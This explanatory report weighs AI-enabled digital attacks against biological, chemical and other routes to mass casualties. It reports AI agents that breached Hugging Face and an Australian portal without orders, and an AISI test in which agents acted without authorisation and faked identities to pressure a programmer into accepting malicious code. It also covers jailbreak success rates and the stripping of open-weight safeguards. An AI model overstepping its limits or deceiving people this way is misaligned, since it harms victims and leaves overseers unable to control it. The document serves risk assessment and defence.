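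A victim may recognise that an intruder is an AI agent without knowing whose it is. On 16 July, the AI platform Hugging Face announced in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that its systems had been breached and that an autonomous agent had carried out the whole attack. It had reported the intrusion to the police but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If OpenAI had stayed silent, identifying the source could have taken much longer.

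Agents have also deceived people without being told to. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking test in July 2026 in which agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented several online identities to pressure a programmer into accepting malicious code, but he refused. AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off safeguards against hacking, so the test is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. But a government that discovered such a campaign might reasonably assume a person had planned it.

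The governments reacted calmly. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach "obviously unacceptable" and complained to OpenAI's chief executive. His deputy, Richard Marles, called its impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Australian police did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including work on a possible criminal offence for companies that fail to prevent such incidents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that these recommendations do not yet create a duty to report. American agencies said they had found no harm, and President Trump ruled out slowing AI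 development.

These reactions are only partly reassuring, because Australia and the United States are allies, the portal held statistics, and the company admitted what its agent had done. If a Chinese company's agent had got into the network of an American missile-warning contractor while the two countries' navies were confronting each other near Taiwan, American officials might not have believed that the agent acted without orders.

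### What would have to go wrong together

A false signal or a misread intrusion would probably start a nuclear war only if several things happened at once. A crisis would have to make an attack seem plausible, and the signal would have to be convincing enough to reach a leader. The leader would also have to feel unable to wait and have no quick way to check with the other side.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two nuclear powers are in a severe crisis 1% of the time. During a crisis, one fake in 100 convinces senior officials. In one in ten of those cases, leaders cannot check the fake in time, and in one in ten of those, they launch nuclear weapons. A fake sent during a crisis then has a one-in-10,000 chance of starting a nuclear war, compared with one in a million for a fake sent at a random time. Accidental false alarms happen whether or not there is a crisis, but a person can wait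 for a crisis to send a fake, and online hoaxers are likely to be most active when public attention is highest.

If a thousand people each sent one fake during the same crisis, and their chances were independent, the total risk would be almost 10%. But the chances would not be independent, because officials would probably become more suspicious after the first few fakes. That suspicion could also do harm, because a leader might dismiss a genuine message from the other side explaining that a launch was an accident.

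The historical record mostly supports those who expect restraint. Schneider and colleagues cite case studies, experiments and wargames that found little or no evidence that cyber operations make crises more violent. Iran did not go to war over Stuxnet. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes, and the United States reportedly carried out a cyberattack instead. In 2026, Trump blamed Minnesota's government, not Iran, for the attack on the state's water utilities. In May 2019, Israel did bomb a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging fire and Hamas has no nuclear weapons.

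Most of these cases lacked the conditions that would make a mistake so dangerous. No leader had to respond within minutes, and none of the attacks is known to have interfered with a nuclear power's warning or command systems. These cases are good evidence that an ordinary cyberattack will not start a nuclear war, even if the victim blames the wrong country, but much weaker evidence about an intrusion into a warning system at the height of a crisis.

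A working hotline may keep a false signal or a misread cyberattack from starting a nuclear war. Washington and Moscow have had one since 1963, and India and Pakistan have lines between their military commanders. But a hotline helps only if someone answers and the caller believes them. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI dangers, the Los Angeles Times reported. If the agreement includes quick warnings about runaway AI agents, it could keep either country from mistaking an intrusion that nobody ordered for an attack.

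## What stands in an attacker's way, and is it holding?

An untrained attacker first needs an AI model that will help. The most capable models now refuse most requests for help with hacking, and their developers reserve the strongest hacking abilities for selected customers. But open-weight models of similar ability have tended to follow within about half a year, and users can remove their safeguards. The restrictions on the leading models therefore give defenders time to fix their systems, but the weakest targets, including many water utilities and hospitals, can't do so that quickly.

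### Getting a model to help

AI companies mainly rely on four safeguards. They train models to refuse harmful requests. They run classifiers, separate programs that look for signs of an attack in a conversation and can block the reply. They ban accounts, and some check a customer's identity before unlocking riskier functions.

A model usually bases a refusal on one conversation, so it may miss a harmful task that someone has split into harmless-looking pieces. A company that examines the user's whole account is more likely to recognize the overall task. OpenAI has widened its monitoring of high-risk users for this reason, and its newer models refuse a broader range of requests from them.

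In RAND's trial with 2025 chatbots, refusals slowed people down more than they stopped them. Aguirre and colleagues report that half of the AI users met a refusal and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups, which is only about one in five of all AI users. Because the participants were in a study, they had less reason than a criminal to worry about a ban or the police.

Refusals have since improved. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI designed and ran these tests itself, and real attackers may try jailbreaks it didn't think of.

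On their own, refusals that fail only 8.5% of the time would not stop a persistent person. Someone who made 20 independent attempts would have an 83% chance of getting at least one answer. But each attempt would also give the classifiers and the company's staff a chance to detect the attacker. One answer may not be much use either, because an attacker usually needs help at many stages.

Determined experts have got past the safeguards of every system AISI described testing in its 2025 review, but few novices could. AISI's experts needed about 40 times as long to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse as another's, though the models came out only six months apart. AISI expected a novice to take far longer than its experts. Safeguards were generally weaker outside biology.

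Hacking is hard to police because professional security testers ask many of the same questions as attackers. A model that refuses too little helps criminals, but refusing too much stops a hospital's own staff from finding flaws. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra's safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI expected more of these interruptions at first than it wants in the long run.

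### Holding back the strongest models

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical cyber level if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working exploits without human help. The second is to invent and carry out a complete attack on a well-protected target when given only a goal. The second ability matters more for untrained attackers, because a goal may be all they can supply.

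OpenAI decided that Astra had reached this level partly because the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and operating system and built working attacks from them. This does not show that Astra could do the same to industrial equipment, but attackers often have to get through ordinary computers to reach it.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical and would slow its development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model two days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company has broadly deployed. OpenAI at first limited Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to give more defenders access later through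 a programme called Daybreak Blue.

Anthropic was more restrictive with Claude Mythos Preview, which it made available only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders. Nozomi Networks' *AI Just Changed Vulnerability Discovery Forever* puts the original membership at roughly 50 organisations and says it was reportedly growing to about 200. Someone who gets past Astra's safeguards may gain much of its hacking ability, whereas the public had no access to Mythos Preview and so could not try. Anthropic's approach is therefore safer against novices, but it also excludes any small utility that is not a member.

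Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). That gives defenders a substantial head start, but the software is safer only once someone fixes the flaws and users install the fixes.

### Half a year's head start

Open-weight models limit how long restricting a model's release can protect people. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, based on tests of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short hacking tasks and nearly seven on long attacks through simulated networks, though AISI had fewer tests of the long attacks.

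Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a newer, similar estimate. It compares GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August, with the best closed models on an index of hacking tests compiled by the research institute Epoch AI. If the lag stays between four and seven months, an open-weight model as good as GPT-6 Astra would appear between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that it can't predict from its own estimate whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models have made since April.

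The gap also depends on the task. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at developing exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. However, The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reported that in tests by the company Vals on simulated company networks, a DeepSeek model completed 73% of tasks, compared with 81% for an OpenAI model available only to trusted partners. It put the cost of each attack with DeepSeek at $2 to $3.

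Open-weight models may therefore be closest to the best closed models at the work needed to attack a badly protected target. An attacker may need only patience and a list of known weaknesses to get into a neglected network, whereas breaking into an up-to-date browser requires a new exploit.

Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, think GLM-5.3 has already brought abilities like those of Mythos Preview to anyone who downloads it. The American government's AI testing centre also judged it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. In a test by the security company Irregular, however, it completed only three of 13 attack scenarios at least once (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). GLM-5.3 can probably do some of what Mythos Preview can, but less reliably.

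A developer can't monitor an open-weight model, ban its users or withdraw it, because the model runs on other people's computers. Anyone with the files can also switch off a classifier or retrain the model not to refuse. Attackers may not need to remove the safeguards, though. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks, and Kimi K3's safeguards blocked none of the hacking its testers asked for. The simple techniques that Fasano and colleagues tried got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but all failed against Claude. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a commercial interest in making a free competitor look dangerous, but the other tests also found weak safeguards.

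### The targets that gain least

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own systems. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI spent two weeks doing this on a copy of its researchers' cloud platform. One model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other people's data. The attack combined five separate steps, and AISI's engineers thought routine checks would probably have missed it. Finding it cost less than £150, and the whole exercise cost less than £1,000 in model fees.

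Most organisations could afford that, but they might struggle to find the staff. When AISI had models read its source code, many of the flaws the models rated "high" or "critical" turned out to be minor or impossible to exploit. AISI's most experienced engineers had to sort through the results, so this method took the most human time, although it was the easiest to start. A small water utility may have nobody who could do that sorting.

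*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) calls such places "trailing-edge organizations". They run old software, employ few security staff and are slow to install fixes. The paper cites British government figures showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Infosecurity Magazine reported that in December 2026 Britain's NCSC advised organisations to deal with flaws within hours and disconnect old systems that they could not repair or monitor. Most British businesses would have to change a great deal to meet that standard.

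Utilities have an additional problem. Nozomi Networks points out that installing a fix on industrial equipment can require a planned outage, if a fix exists at all. An operator who shuts down a pump to update it has to be sure that it will start again. Nozomi also thought that Glasswing lacked specialists in industrial equipment. Nozomi sells security for such equipment and wants to join, but its argument is sound, since using a model to find a flaw in a controller doesn't establish whether the plant can run safely during the repair.

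American inspections show that many of the weaknesses are basic. In May 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that over 70% of the water systems it had inspected since the previous September did not fully comply with a law requiring them to assess risks and plan for emergencies. Some still had factory passwords. Many of the failures may have been in paperwork, so the 70% figure doesn't measure how many systems were easy to hack. The EPA's inspector general provided better evidence later that year by scanning 1,062 systems from the internet and finding critical or high-risk flaws in 97, which together served about 27 million people.

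The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and most of them serve small towns that can't easily pay for a security specialist. The EPA tried to make basic protection compulsory, but withdrew the rule after states and industry groups challenged it in court. A researcher interviewed for *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) said that recent cuts to federal cybersecurity resources have made towns more vulnerable.

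Hospitals have more staff but also far more equipment. The FBI warned in 2022, citing industry research, that 53% of connected devices in hospitals had known critical flaws. A hospital can't simply switch off a scanner or a ward's monitors for a day to update them, and the manufacturer may have stopped supplying fixes. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says a hospital can't change its tactics within a week, as a ransomware crew can.

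Much of the help publicly offered since August 2026 has been advice or access to tools. American agencies told owners of Siemens controllers how to protect them, the NCSC published its list in December, and OpenAI promised defenders more access to Astra. This helps organisations most when they already have someone to act on it. A security executive told Sabin that guidance alone would not keep pace with attackers.

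Some of the best protection against novices is cheap. A utility can block the methods behind most of the recent attacks on water systems by changing its factory passwords and taking its controllers off the internet. This doesn't require advanced AI, but the utility does have to know which controllers it owns and how they are connected. With these changes in place, attackers would have to come through the office network, where newer models are much more capable than a beginner but also have more chances to set off an alarm.

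### Does AI favour attack or defence?

Murphy and Stone start from a 2019 analysis by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who argued that whether more investment helps attackers or defenders depends on how much both sides already invest. When both invest little, it helps attackers, because they probably find flaws that the defender has missed. When both invest heavily, it helps defenders, who can eventually find nearly all the flaws.

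A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a system has n flaws, attackers find each one with probability a, and defenders find and fix each one first with probability d. Then:

Chance that attackers have a usable flaw = 1 − (1 − a × (1 − d))ⁿ

With 20 flaws, and AI helping both sides equally, the results are:

| Share of flaws that each side finds | Chance that attackers have a usable flaw |
|---|---|
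| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

AI could therefore make a system much easier to attack for several years and still make it safer in the end. Those who say AI favours attackers and those who say it favours defenders may both be right, but about different periods. The lower half of the table applies only to defenders who keep up. If attackers find 99% of the flaws while a utility fixes 10%, an attack is almost certainly possible.

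New software brings new flaws, as Murphy and Stone acknowledge, so defenders never finish fixing them. An attacker may also need several flaws at once, or none if the system still uses its factory password.

Publishing a fix for open-source software creates a temporary danger, because attackers can study the fix to learn what was wrong before users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this on six recent versions of the Firefox browser. The AI model GLM-5.3 produced working attacks from published fixes for about $1,000 of computing. The attacks would have let an attacker read a victim's files and steal passwords once the victim opened a web page. Firefox users usually receive updates quickly, but a water plant may have to wait for its next planned shutdown to install one.

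Supporters of open-weight models reply that defenders need them too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Defenders do have lasting advantages, since they can examine code that attackers cannot see and one fix can protect every customer who installs it. Papadatos thinks Delangue overstates the case because attackers move faster. His objection is strongest for hospitals and utilities over the next few years, and weaker for a technology company that can update everything overnight.

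Murphy and Stone argue that many neglected organisations have escaped attack because criminals could not make enough money from them. AI may remove that protection too. Suppose breaking into a small utility costs $5,000 in skilled labour and has a 10% chance of bringing in a $20,000 ransom. The attacker would lose $3,000 on average. If an AI agent could do the work for $100 with the same chance of success, the attacker would gain $1,900 on average.

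A small utility was protected from people who want to kill by their lack of skill, not by the small ransom it could pay, since they were never after money. A wave of attacks for money might make killing harder, because Murphy and Stone found that companies tend to spend much more on security after an attack. But a utility that pays a ransom may have little left to spend on better equipment.

### Would a novice get caught?

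A novice who uses a company's AI service is probably easier to catch than a skilled hacker, because the novice has to ask for help with the most incriminating parts, which an expert can do alone. The company has the conversation, the account and usually a payment record, and even a question about how to avoid detection is a warning sign.

But the company has to notice in time. After Anthropic discovered the Chinese campaign of 2025, it spent ten days tracing the campaign's extent and banned accounts as it found them. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through AISI's Zero Energy network took just over five hours. Only automatic monitoring that can interrupt an attack would be quick enough to stop one that fast, and OpenAI has added such monitoring to Astra.

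Victims may not notice an attack. During AISI's exercise on its own cloud platform, a basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the agent's activity. A more advanced system flagged some of the agent's more aggressive behaviour, such as repeated attempts to obtain passwords and other credentials. A capable security team might catch more, but many of the organisations described above do not have one.

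An account ban can also come too late to prevent harm, or too early for there to be enough evidence to involve the police. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in Canada, over messages about violence. It considered telling the police but decided the threat did not seem imminent enough. In February 2026 the same person shot eight people dead. The attack involved no hacking, but it shows how hard it is to distinguish the rare user who will act from the many who only write about violence.

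Attackers are easier to identify after an attack than before it. Murphy and Stone explain that investigators have often relied on traces such as a hacker's coding habits, malware used in earlier attacks, and the place an attack came from. AI could remove some of these, since many people using the same model might produce similar code. Investigators would then depend more on the AI company's records, which would not exist if the attacker ran an open-weight model on their own computer. The largest open-weight models need far more powerful hardware than most people own, so a novice would probably have to rent it. Renting usually leaves a payment record but may not leave a record of the conversation with the model.

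The threat of prison deters many people who hack for money or fun, and Murphy and Stone think it prevents some attacks that would otherwise pay. In February 2025 Japanese police arrested three teenagers accused of using ChatGPT to help them break into a mobile phone company's systems. News of such arrests may well discourage other teenagers, but it would do much less to discourage someone who expects to die or wants to be famous for the killing. That person can be stopped only if somebody notices the preparations.

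## Are digital routes more or less plausible than biological and other routes?

Killing dozens of people is far easier with a gun or a vehicle than with a computer. Hacking becomes a serious alternative only for killing larger numbers. AI can do more of the work in a digital attack than in a biological, chemical or radiological one, and a digital attack requires hardly any materials. But a contagious germ could kill more people than almost any digital attack. The one digital route to millions of deaths, tricking a nuclear power into war, works only if a government makes a catastrophic mistake.

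### The routes side by side

The table rates each route for a novice with AI. An attack "succeeds" if it causes the event itself, such as a blackout, a missile strike or an outbreak. Breaking into a network is not enough. The weapons row covers only conventional weapons, since a novice has almost no chance of launching a nuclear missile directly.

| Route | Materials | Skill AI can supply | Skill AI cannot supply | Deaths if it succeeds | Does the harm spread by itself? | Can people reverse it? | Does it depend on others' decisions? |
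|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure attack | Computer | Most of the hacking | Practice on the real plant | Usually none; thousands at worst | Rarely | Often, within hours or days | Partly |
| Weapon takeover | Computer, often a radio | Finding flaws in ordinary software | Access to closed systems | A few to hundreds | No | Not after firing | Often |
| Nuclear deception | Computer or phone | Convincing fakes | Access to leaders and warning systems | Up to many millions | Yes, through retaliation | Only before launch | Almost entirely |
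| Biological attack | Germ or toxin, laboratory | Planning and advice | Laboratory technique | None to millions | Yes, if contagious | Slowly | Little |
| Chemical attack | Restricted chemicals, equipment | Planning and advice | Safe production and handling | Usually few; thousands at worst | No | Partly, by evacuation and treatment | Little |
| Radiological attack | Radioactive source | Planning and advice | Safe handling | Usually few | No | Partly, by clean-up | Little |
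| Guns or vehicles | Gun or vehicle | Very little | Very little | Up to dozens | No | No, but police can cut it short | Little |

A computer and an internet connection are enough to start most digital attacks, although hijacking a drone usually takes radio equipment nearby. Guns are easy to buy only in some countries, but many people can rent a van. Kits for assembling and growing proteins and viruses cost a few hundred dollars online, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. An attacker would also need a dangerous germ and somewhere to work on it. Governments restrict the chemicals used to make nerve agents and license the strongest radioactive sources. An AI model can explain what these materials do but cannot supply them.

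Novices also face different obstacles on each route. In a digital attack, they mainly lack access and a chance to practise, because AI can do much of the technical work. Chemical and biological attacks require hands-on laboratory work, and even Aum Shinrikyo, which had its own production plant, used impure sarin in Tokyo. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that a drug-discovery model had proposed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in under six hours. The result is alarming, but nobody made the molecules, and new designs would be of little use to a terrorist who cannot make a known poison.

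The death tolls in the table come from past events where possible. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and a cult in Oregon that contaminated salad bars in 1984 made 751 people ill and killed none. The World Health Organization estimated that the Covid-19 pandemic, whatever its origin, caused about 15 million excess deaths in two years. Iraq's air force killed thousands of people with chemical weapons in Halabja in 1988, but amateurs would not have military aircraft. Radioactive material that scavengers took from an abandoned clinic in Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987 contaminated about 250 people and killed four. A gunman in Las Vegas killed 60 people in 2017.

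Biological and nuclear attacks stand out because the harm can grow after the attacker has stopped. If each infected person infects two others, one case leads to about a thousand new cases in the tenth round of infection and a million in the twentieth. In a nuclear war, governments would escalate the conflict themselves. Malicious software can also copy itself, as NotPetya did, but it mostly disables computers rather than killing people, and staff can often switch to manual control and restore the computers from backups.

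The last column matters most for nuclear deception, since a leader has to believe the fake and decide to launch. An infrastructure attack depends less on other people, but operators still have to miss the problem or fail to correct it. A crew may have to load or arm a hijacked weapon. A contagious germ spreads without anyone's cooperation, although people can slow it by isolating themselves. Most of the obstacles to a biological attack therefore come while the attacker is trying to make the weapon, whereas most of the obstacles to a digital attack come after the break-in.

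A long series of early obstacles can prevent harm as effectively as a good safety valve. Olvera's *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* lists steps such as obtaining the germ, growing it, keeping it stable and releasing it. She thinks AI helps substantially only with obtaining the germ.

### Two studies of novices and biology

Two 2026 studies measured how much AI helps novices with biology, with seemingly contradictory headline results. AI made no clear difference to whether novices could finish a series of laboratory tasks in one study, but it made them several times as likely to answer difficult questions correctly in the other.

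*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week randomised trial, run in the summer of 2025, with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls it the largest and longest in-person trial of its kind. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers.

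Participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and materials but no instructions.

Four of the 77 people with AI finished all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference is too small to suggest that AI made people worse, because two more finishers would have put the AI group ahead. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

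Other results from the trial suggest modest help. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and it succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have somewhat lowered people's chances or more than doubled them.

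Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. These included questions about faults in experiments and programming tasks related to biology, but no laboratory work. The study's best-known result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. That number is in fact a ratio of odds:

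Odds = share of answers that are right ÷ share that are wrong

Accuracy improved greatly, from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.5-fold. The 95% interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, excludes 1, the value that would mean no effect. But more than four out of five answers were still wrong.

On a test of practical virology, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without. Expert virologists scored 22%, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and might have done better with more time. Hindustan Times reported that the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own, so many novices would have done better by submitting the best model's answers.

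Both studies can be right because they measured different things, and someone who can correctly answer a question about cells may still be unable to keep them alive. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera explains that biologists learn much of their work by practising beside someone experienced. Students may need more than 50 attempts to move a small amount of liquid correctly with a pipette. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because they could watch somebody do the work.

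As in the hacking studies, the scoring also matters, because one trial counted people who finished a whole series of tasks while the other gave credit for each answer. Novices also have trouble noticing bad advice. According to Homeland Security Newswire, an analysis by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found that models in the laboratory trial often gave incorrect advice, so missing hands-on skill was not the only problem. The result is therefore less reassuring about newer models, which will probably make fewer mistakes even if they still cannot do the physical work.

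There appear to be no published results yet from laboratory trials of novices using 2026 models. In November, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, an AI developer, described a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Reflection concluded that neither its own model nor Kimi K3 gave material help. But the trial compared the two models with each other and involved no laboratory work, so it is weak evidence about what a novice could make. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials with more capable models.

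Forecasters expect AI's help to novices in the laboratory to grow slowly. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of the 2025 laboratory trial (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would finish, about five times the actual figure. After learning the result, forecasters expected 7% to finish in a repeat with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models. They may have lowered their forecasts too far. RAND's 2025 hacking trial also found that chatbots helped novices little, but within a year an AI agent solved the same challenges by itself.

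An AI agent on a laptop cannot run an equivalent retest in biology, because it cannot do laboratory work. Robots could change that. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a study of AI agents on biology tasks, an OpenAI model wrote a procedure that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA. A novice would still need the robot, the supplies and probably someone to fix problems. But if laboratories that take orders over the internet became common and checked their customers badly, a biological attack would become more like a digital one.

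These trials may not predict real attacks well. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect. The participants got their materials for free, which made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. But they had only 20 hours a week and could not study at home, while an attacker could work for a year.

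### How experts rank the dangers

Surveys of experts are less useful for comparing the routes than their headlines suggest, because few of them ask about cyberattacks separately.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent expert survey. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. In late 2025, 272 AI experts rated 24 risks over the following five years. They rated "Weapons and cyberattacks" among the most severe, giving it an average 21% chance of catastrophe if governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks, and 12% if they took practical and cost-effective ones. More than a quarter of the experts put it among their top three concerns, the largest share for any risk.

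But the category combines hacking with autonomous, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so an expert who feared only an engineered plague could have given the same answer as one who feared only a blackout. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to society on a comparable scale. Ten outbreaks as costly as NotPetya would reach the financial threshold without killing anyone. An attack that killed 60 people would count only as "substantial" harm, the middle of the study's five levels.

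The percentages also look high. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this reading because the risks are probably connected. They also note that their experts are not trained forecasters.

Parry and colleagues asked forecasters the narrower question of how likely people were to cause a disease outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3% before the forecasters learned the result of the laboratory trial and 0.2% afterwards. The first answers varied widely, with the middle half running from 0.005% to 1%. When forecasters were asked to imagine a new trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed,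 the median rose only to 0.7%. They evidently thought that lack of skill was one obstacle among several.

There seems to be no comparable published forecast of deaths from a cyberattack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants estimated the chance of disasters that would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave nuclear war a 4% chance and engineered germs 0.8%, while specialists gave them 8% and 3%. Both groups thought nuclear war more likely, but their estimates covered nuclear war from any cause, and hacking may account for very little of that risk.

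RAND researchers led by Michael Vermeer asked in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) whether AI could kill every human being. They examined nuclear war, engineered germs and deliberate overheating of the planet. They could not show that AI would definitely be able to cause extinction in any of these ways, but they could not rule it out either. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, because people are so numerous and widely scattered. The report did not treat an attack on power or water as a separate route to extinction. That is reasonable in a study of extinction, but it does not help us judge whether such an attack could kill 50 people.

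The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews evidence but does not rank the dangers by probability. It notes that criminals and state hackers already use AI, and that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices develop biological weapons. The evidence of actual misuse is therefore stronger for hacking, although biological weapons raise greater fear of mass deaths.

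### Is biology worse, or do people underrate hacking?

People who worry most about biology point out that one successful attack could be enough to cause mass casualties, because a contagious germ spreads from person to person and nobody can stop it everywhere at once. A vaccine is the closest equivalent to a software fix, but it has to be given to each person individually. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were exceptionally fast, reached the public about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

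This argument applies only to germs that spread well. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, so an anthrax attack is more like a chemical one. Transformer notes that successful biological attacks are extremely rare. This could be because they are very hard or because few people attempt them, and the low death toll from hacking could have the same explanations.

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) makes the strongest case that people underrate hacking. Dubber and Lazar argue that a robot weapon that escapes control soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, while a software agent can copy itself and keep attacking. States have reasons to build such agents and aim them at electricity, fuel and water, since threatening civilians is a powerful way to coerce an enemy. Dubber and Lazar fear that states will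 deploy the agents before testing them properly and then lose control of them.

In 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government portal without orders, which supports part of Dubber and Lazar's argument. But they write about weapons that states build, and a novice would have to steal one or find a leaked copy. They also admit that the last stage of an attack, in which the agent carries out its mission, is the least developed. In their worked example, the agent wipes a country's voter records before an election, which would cause a political crisis but not physically hurt anybody.

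A software agent isn't limited by physical supplies, so it can attack as many plants as it can reach, but each plant has its own valves, reserves and operators. To kill 100,000 people, the lower limit in the outbreak forecast, attackers would have to kill, for example, 50 people at each of 2,000 sites. No cyberattack is known to have killed 50 people at a single site. Attackers would need to hit far fewer targets to cause a long blackout during extreme heat, but they would depend on the weather and would have to damage equipment in ways that engineers could not quickly repair.

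Both sides can be right if one counts events and the other counts deaths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that novices make 10,000 serious digital attempts and ten biological ones over some period:

| | Attempts | Chance that each succeeds | Deaths if it succeeds | Expected events | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 50 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Biological | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 0.01 | 10,000 |

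A digital mass-casualty event is ten times as likely here as a biological one, but biology accounts for nearly all the expected deaths. It would still account for about 95% of those deaths if digital attempts were a hundred times as numerous. The result would change if even a very small share of digital attempts led to nuclear war, so that route deserves attention despite its low probability.

AI may also reduce the obstacles to biological and digital attacks at different speeds. Better models and laboratory robots could reduce the skill that a biological attacker needs, and few obstacles would remain after a successful release. AI has already made it much easier to break into digital systems, and the remaining obstacles are largely physical equipment and human judgement. On present evidence, a novice with AI probably has a better chance of killing dozens of people by digital means than with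 a germ, but a germ is the more plausible way to kill hundreds of thousands unless a government also makes a mistake.

### Hacking in support of another attack

A novice might also use hacking to make a shooting, a bombing or an outbreak deadlier, for instance by delaying ambulances. The hacking would not have to kill anyone by itself, and the other attack could go ahead even if the hacking failed.

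States already combine digital and physical attacks. About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, including some that Ukraine's armed forces used. Western governments blamed Russia. The invasion did not depend on the hack, and Ukraine's forces found other ways to communicate.

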